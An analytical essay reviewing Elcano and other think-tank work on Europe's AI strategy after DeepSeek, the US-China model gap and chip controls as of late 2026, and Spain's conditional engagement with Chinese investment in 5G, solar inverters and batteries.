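Faÿçal Hafied, who wrote a report for Elcano on Spain's technology strategy, drew a more hopeful lesson from DeepSeek. In *EU can be relevant in AI through frugal development* (2025), he described two paths for Europe. It could borrow jointly and invest €750 billion to €800 billion a year across its economy, as Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had proposed. Or it could develop AI frugally, as China had, with chips designed for inference, alternatives to American software, and shared research.

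The frugal path suits a continent with no technology giants and little venture capital. Another advantage is that inference is a more open market than training, where Nvidia dominates. But Hafied takes the $6 million figure at face value, although it excludes earlier research and the cost of the chips. Lower barriers to entry also help American and Chinese companies, which can use the same techniques on many more chips.

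Another difficulty is that Hafied's own list of Chinese techniques includes distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Someone has to pay for the larger model first, so a European developer who saved money this way would depend on American or Chinese companies to keep improving their models and to keep allowing distillation.

The remaining obstacles he names are language and reliance on foreign infrastructure, which have little to do with the cost of a training run. The EU has 24 official languages, which leaves less training text and a smaller market for each. Even Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known AI developer, depends on American cloud infrastructure.

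### What had happened by late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, are Chinese. No European model is among the best in either group.

Estimates of how far China trails the US depend on the measure used. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177. In September, Tom's Hardware reported a similar estimate from Mozilla in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

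Other estimates compare test scores. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the difference at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, gives about 3% for October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages may make the race look closer than it is, because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. The counts in days are easier to interpret, but they leave out any stronger models that companies keep private, because their scores aren't known.

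The ranking partly supports Hafied. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot, which makes Kimi, yet Amazon's open-weight model is nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. A smaller company can therefore do well with less money, but so far only Chinese ones have.

García García's expectations about the industry have mostly held. He thought DeepSeek would boost open models without ending closed ones, much as the free operating system Linux kept Microsoft from extending its monopoly to data centres. He also doubted that DeepSeek would become the single open standard, and Moonshot and Zhipu have since produced leading models. Computing power still matters too. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese companies may give up some performance for efficiency.

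His forecast about US chip policy was less accurate. He expected the restrictions from the last days of the Biden administration to stay and probably to tighten. But in May 2025, two months before his paper came out, the Commerce Department had announced that it was rescinding Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. By December it had also opened the way for sales of the H200 to China. Washington still withholds its newest chips from China, however, and the controls still hurt Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, and listed export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Ahmed's figure is a projection, so it could prove right without contradicting the 93 days that Raschka measured.

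García García was right to doubt that Washington would follow the EU's lead on the AI Act, but the EU can now do a good deal alone. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Using these powers doesn't require other countries to copy the law, but it does depend on companies wanting the European market enough to comply. Hafied had pointed out that companies could use different algorithms in Europe and carry on as before elsewhere.

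The EU has moved more slowly on its own technology. It postponed its Tech Sovereignty Package three times in the first part of 2026, according to a paper from the business school Esade (2026).

China has meanwhile shown that access to its models is a political decision. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the controls would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

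A European company can therefore keep using the Chinese models it has already downloaded, but it can't be sure of getting new ones. García García had already noted that publishing open AI models from China was difficult without government approval. The draft is also relevant to Bruegel's 2025 prediction that AI would split into separate American and Chinese worlds, with Europe unlikely to be able to work in both. Europe still can, though the American and Chinese governments have given themselves ways to stop it.

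### The newest chips or the cheapest?

García de Viedma ends his Pax Silica analysis for the Elcano Royal Institute with two possible futures. If AI keeps advancing through ever larger and more expensive models, power will go to whoever controls the newest chips, mostly the US and its partners. If models become good enough for most uses and progress slows, the ability to make chips quickly and cheaply will matter more, which would benefit China and its partners in Southeast Asia.

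Progress showed no sign of slowing in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how well OpenAI's base models predict text they have not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that their error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This favours the first future. However, standard scaling laws implied a slowdown, so better methods probably produced much of the improvement, and methods are harder to restrict with export controls than chips are.

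The best evidence for the second future is Mozilla's finding that Chinese open-weight models are drastically cheaper to use than American ones, although they lag on some tests. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the US, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Borràs (2025), in *Open models and practical propagation*, an essay for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, argues that the countries that gained most from technologies such as steam and electricity were those that spread them through their economies, whoever invented them. By that reasoning, cheaper models might matter more than a lead of a few months. The gains from those earlier technologies took ten or twenty years to appear, so a single year of AI adoption can't show whether AI will follow the same pattern.

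García de Viedma's second future requires both good-enough models and slower progress, and only the first has begun to appear. A bank might use a cheap model for routine letters and pay for the best one to search its software for security flaws, so suppliers of both kinds of model could grow for some time.

Cheap Chinese models are also weak evidence that China can make AI chips cheaply. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia hardware, and García García reported that Huawei planned to make only 100,000 of its Ascend 910C AI chips in 2025, when Nvidia was selling a million H20s in China alone. China would have to close much of that production gap before cheap manufacturing could decide the contest.

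García de Viedma advises Europe to build alliances with large and middle powers and to prepare for more modular and efficient chips. Hafied's inference chips would fit that plan. They would be a good investment if demand for inexpensive AI keeps growing, but European companies that need the most capable models would still have to buy them from the US.

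## How should Spain and the EU deal with Chinese technology and investment?

The strongest suppliers of batteries, electric cars and solar equipment are Chinese, and some want to build factories in Europe. Elcano has been publishing work since 2021 on how much access Spain should give them.

### From diversification to conditions

Mario Esteban and 16 colleagues made 23 recommendations in Real Instituto Elcano's *España ante la rivalidad estratégica entre China y Estados Unidos* (2021). One was "asymmetric diversification", under which Spain should stay open to cooperating with both China and the United States but not stand midway between them, because its values and interests are closer to Washington's. Spain also had closer economic ties with the United States, whose companies had invested €87 billion there and directly employed 204,000 people, compared with €11 billion and 22,000 for Chinese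 companies. The group also wanted Spain and the EU to identify the strategic goods for which they relied on outsiders, and to depend less on countries that were undemocratic or with which they had strategic disputes, both of which were true of China.

Two years later, *Spain's informal China policy* (Esteban and Armanini, 2023) mostly described what the government was doing. Spain had no official China strategy, but Esteban and Armanini found its policy coherent, since the two main parties agreed on it and officials took the EU's approach as their guide. They thought Spain still missed opportunities because, without a strategy, each ministry followed its own plan. The foreign and defence ministries worried more about geopolitics, while the economy and industry ministries focused more on business and usually had more influence.

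Esteban and Armanini also said that Spain, which had once tried to attract as much Chinese investment as possible, now screened investments before they went ahead. They linked this change to China's dominance in sectors such as solar energy, and to purchases such as the shipping company COSCO's takeover of Spanish port terminals in 2017.

By June 2026 the emphasis was back on attracting investment, this time with conditions. In *La estrategia de España respecto a China*, Otero Iglesias (2026) again finds a coherent policy without a strategy document. He writes that Spain has not so far seen the Chinese-run terminals in Bilbao, Valencia and Barcelona as a strategic problem. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 account, in which a port deal helped bring about the screening. The policy had changed direction since then, so if it was coherent in both years, "coherent" can only mean that ministries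 were not contradicting each other.

Relations with Washington, which Esteban and Cristina de Esperanza cover in the Spanish chapter of the 2025 ETNC report, edited by Esteban and Otero-Iglesias, help explain the change. Under President Biden, Spain agreed to host two more American destroyers at its Rota naval base. On the day he returned to office, President Trump threatened Spain with 100% tariffs, having mistaken it for a member of the BRICS group of emerging economies. When Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez visited Beijing in April 2025, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said moving closer to China would be "cutting your own throat". Spain avoided a quarrel and sent its economy minister to Washington. According to Otero-Iglesias, Trump's threats have convinced the government that it was right to keep talking to Beijing.

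The visit also strained the agreement between the parties. The conservative Partido Popular accused Sánchez of endangering relations with Washington. Otero Iglesias plays this down as media noise, and neither he nor Esteban and de Esperanza report any change in the party's policy.

### Does China threaten Spain less than Germany?

Otero Iglesias bases his case on Spain's history as a technological follower. Germany, the Netherlands and a few other countries have led in advanced industry for much of the past two centuries, while Spain has mostly imported and adapted technology, often through foreign companies that built factories there. He argues that Spain therefore has less to lose from China's rise than those countries do, and can learn from China as it learned from earlier leaders.

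He supports this by contrasting two waves of Chinese competition. The first, in the 2000s, involved cheap consumer goods and hit Spanish makers of textiles and shoes hard. It later reached solar panels and wind turbines. The second, known as China Shock 2.0, is in advanced industries such as electric cars, batteries and robotics, where German companies face Chinese rivals directly at home and abroad.

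Otero Iglesias takes his regional evidence from a map by Federico Bartalucci. It classifies about 240 EU regions by how far their industries overlap with those in which EU imports from China surged between 2019 and 2024, and by how employment by sector changed over the same years. Stuttgart, Saxony and much of Bavaria fall in the most exposed group. The Basque Country, Aragon, Catalonia and Madrid are also exposed, but Otero Iglesias judges them relatively resilient.

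The source for the map is a LinkedIn post, which is weak support for such an important claim. Even if the map is accurate, it doesn't prove that Chinese imports caused the job losses, because the period also includes the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which hit German industry especially hard. The map may also understate Germany's problem, because imports into the EU don't include the sales that German companies lose to Chinese rivals in other markets.

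Other evidence supports the German half of the argument. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned in May 2026 that concentrating car, machinery and chemical production in China could weaken innovation in traditional manufacturing centres and give Beijing leverage over Berlin. Euronews' *Germany resists EU members' push for a tougher stance on China* (2026) reports the warning and a 9.7% fall in German exports to China over a year.

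The argument is weaker for Spain. By Otero Iglesias's own figures, the car industry accounts for about 10% of Spain's GDP and two million jobs, and cars are at the centre of the new wave of Chinese competition. Foreign groups such as Volkswagen and Stellantis own most of the big plants, so a crisis at a German carmaker could close a Spanish factory. He also argues that Spain came through the first shock with little lasting damage, and points to Inditex, which owns Zara and is still the world's largest fashion group. But Inditex's success is little evidence of how people who lost jobs in textile mills fared.

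### Selective engagement in three industries

*Spain* (2026), the Elcano Royal Institute's chapter in the ETNC report, describes how the policy works in mobile networks, solar power, and cars and batteries. The government treats these three sectors very differently.

By early 2026, Spain's main operators had effectively removed Huawei from their 5G core networks, which handle the most sensitive functions. They were still installing its equipment in the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that connect phones. The operators removed Huawei from the core without a government ban. A 2022 law allows the government to label a supplier high-risk and keep it out of critical parts of the network, but Esteban and Armanini found that the government was slow to apply it. Leaving the decision to the operators kept costs down, but it also means that no binding rule stops them from going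 back to Huawei.

The European Commission wants binding rules. Its proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act would let it designate, and in effect restrict, products for which Europe's dependence on very few suppliers creates a serious security risk (Arcesati 2026, in *EU*). Spain has been reluctant to support explicit bans, citing the cost and the delay to its networks. The revision was still a proposal when the ETNC report came out in June 2026. If it becomes law, Spain may have to give up its distinction between core and radio networks.

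Solar power has had much less scrutiny. Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which manufacturers must be able to access remotely for updates. The Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow shipped more than half of the world's inverters in 2023. The Elcano Royal Institute says large Spanish solar plants reflect that dominance, but gives no figure for Spain. Arcesati puts China's share of Europe's inverter supply at over 80% and estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Reports of undisclosed communication devices in some Chinese inverters have added to fears of sabotage.

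Spanish operators have removed Huawei from the core of the phone network, while solar developers use its equipment to connect power plants to the grid. Risk is at most part of the reason. Operators could turn to European suppliers such as Nokia, which took over Telefónica's 5G core, whereas Spain wants to build solar plants quickly and Chinese inverters are cheap. The institute says that cost and speed drive policy here more than security does. The Commission has begun to look at the risk, and its cybersecurity proposal could cover inverters too.

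The government is trying to attract Chinese car and battery companies. Chinese brands sold more than 100,000 cars in Spain in 2025 and had over 20% of the electric car market. The largest investment is a joint venture between the Chinese battery maker CATL and Stellantis, which plan to spend up to €4.1 billion on a battery plant in Zaragoza. In Barcelona, the Chinese carmaker Chery has joined the Spanish company Ebro to build cars at a former Nissan factory. The government wants both projects to use Spanish suppliers and pass on knowledge. Otero Iglesias adds that the Barcelona plant should become a centre for research and development, not just assemble parts from China.

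Reports that CATL might bring in 2,000 Chinese workers to build the Zaragoza plant caused a public row in 2025. The government replied that most would stay only during construction. By June 2026 it had granted about 300 visas, and the plant was not yet operating. CATL says Chinese staff will make up less than 10% of the workforce once production starts. Spanish unions want training, good jobs and more technology transfer, but they have not tried to stop the project.

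The visa figure answers part of the complaint, although it isn't a final total. A low share of Chinese staff wouldn't settle the question of technology, because a plant can hire Spaniards for almost every job and still get its designs and key materials from China.

### Can Europe do to China what China did to the West?

Otero Iglesias calls his recommendation "reverse Deng", an idea he takes from François Godement, a French specialist on China. Deng Xiaoping opened China to foreign capital and technology from the late 1970s to modernise it. Europe, which is behind in batteries, would admit Chinese companies on condition that they bring technology, jobs and local production. Otero Iglesias thinks cheap Chinese equipment would also lower the cost of the green transition and free public money for research into the next generation of technology.

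The first obstacle is that Spain lacks a strong legal basis for imposing such conditions, as the Elcano Royal Institute concedes, so the government relies on negotiated understandings and informal commitments. Spain has expanded its screening of foreign investment since 2020, but it does so to manage security risks, without presuming that Chinese money is unwelcome. The EU was also strengthening its screening rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens screening of foreign investment* (2026). Screening can protect sensitive assets but is a poor way to make investors share know-how.

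Spain also has less bargaining power than China had under Deng, whose government controlled access to the whole Chinese market. In the EU, each national government negotiates with the companies that want to build plants on its territory, so if Spain insists on technology transfer, CATL can build its next plant in a country that doesn't. Arcesati warns of a race to the bottom as governments compete for Chinese battery projects.

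The Chinese government can also block technology transfers. In July 2025 it added newer battery technologies to its export controls, including ways of making cathodes for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type planned for Zaragoza. Chinese companies need a licence to transfer these technologies abroad. CATL could therefore keep all its promises to Spain about jobs and suppliers and still be unable to share its most valuable knowledge.

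Spain's own history is also a reason for doubt. Otero Iglesias writes that foreign investment brought the country jobs and exports but limited its role in research and design. He wants Spain to absorb Chinese technology as it absorbed earlier technology, but without stronger conditions the result could be the same. Savings from cheap solar panels will not automatically reach research budgets either, since much of the benefit would go to power companies and their customers.

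The EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act could remove some of these obstacles, which is one reason Spain supports it. The Commission presented it on 4 March 2026, and Otero Iglesias reports that the Spanish government was in direct contact with the commissioner responsible, Stéphane Séjourné, during the drafting. Verellen writes in *How European Is 'European'* that the act aims to raise manufacturing from 14.3% of the EU's GDP in 2024 to 20% by 2035. It would give European-made goods preference in public purchasing and support schemes for sectors such as cars and clean technology, and attach conditions to foreign investment.

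Common conditions would make it harder for companies to play one government off against another. The purchasing preference could also help, because Chery would have a reason to buy more parts locally if a car assembled in Barcelona from mostly Chinese parts did not count as European. But the Act can't make Beijing issue export licences.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states disagree about what should count as European, because the Commission's text would treat goods from many of the EU's trade partners as equivalent to European ones. In September, Euronews' *European Parliament's report tightens investment conditions in the EU* (2026) described a push in Parliament for stricter terms. Ministers debated the Act again on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026).

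The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *EU's Industrial Accelerator Act risks 'counterproductive effects'* (2026) that a chamber representing more than 1,000 Chinese-owned businesses in the EU has objected to the investment conditions. The objection suggests that Chinese investors expect the conditions to burden them, which the conditions would have to do to work.

### The case against Spain's policy

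Critics can cite Elcano's own work, in which Esteban's group warned in 2021 that deep divisions between member states over the US and China could threaten the EU's existence. In late 2024, after Sánchez had visited China, Spain abstained in the vote on EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The tariffs passed anyway and gave Chinese companies a reason to make cars inside the EU. Otero Iglesias says openly that Spain wants a share of the production that trade barriers push into Europe. Spain can gain factories from tariffs it did not vote for, while Beijing puts more of the blame on the governments that did. If every country behaved this way, there would be no tariffs and Chinese companies would have less reason to build cars in the EU.

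The next objection is that the Zaragoza plant would deepen Spain's reliance on Chinese technology and materials, and the institute accepts that it would. Oertel (2026) warns Europeans against aiming only for the most comfortable place they can get in an economic order that China dominates. A country used to adapting foreign technology may find such a place especially easy to accept.

The US response is also a risk. In the EU chapter of the 2025 report, Paula Oliver Llorente and Otero-Iglesias note that the US could treat goods made in Europe by Chinese-funded factories as Chinese. A plant that Spain had attracted to produce exports might then lose access to the American market.

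The strongest example of a security risk is a set of Interior Ministry contracts, worth about €12 million, for Huawei equipment to store court-authorised wiretaps. Spanish media revealed the contracts in July 2025, and senior members of the US Congress called for a review of the intelligence that the US shares with Spain. The ministry said the system was secure, and supplying storage equipment doesn't by itself give a company access to the data on it. But it is hard to explain why Huawei was too risky for the core of a phone network and acceptable for police intercepts. Otero Iglesias does not discuss the wiretap contracts. In August the government cancelled a separate contract for Huawei equipment in the network that connects Spanish universities and research centres, citing strategic autonomy. Connected cars raise similar questions, and the institute admits that Spain's plans for governing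 their data are less developed than its plans for jobs and suppliers.

Otero Iglesias replies that Spain is calibrating the EU's policy and doesn't want to leave it. He says Spain has fully supported investment screening and coordinated trade defence and, unlike some governments closer to Beijing, does not try to undermine the European consensus. "Fully" is too strong, since Spain abstained on car tariffs and has been reluctant over Huawei. But Spain didn't try to block the tariffs. On the Industrial Accelerator Act, it is asking Brussels for common rules that would limit Spain's own freedom to make deals, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted to go its own way.

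"Calibration" also both describes the policy and defends it, and Otero Iglesias often moves from one to the other. His account of the visits to Beijing and the talks with investors describes what the government does. When he writes that Europe "must" admit Chinese companies on conditions, or needs a common budget to finance industry, he is giving his own advice, though he says Spain's elites broadly agree about the budget. The distinction matters more than usual because serving ministers sit on the institute's board.

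His advice also depends on reforms that Spain can't make without the agreement of other governments. He writes that working with China makes sense only if Europe also develops its own technology, coordinates its industrial policy and finds the money for long-term investment. The Chinese factories may be running long before those reforms are agreed.
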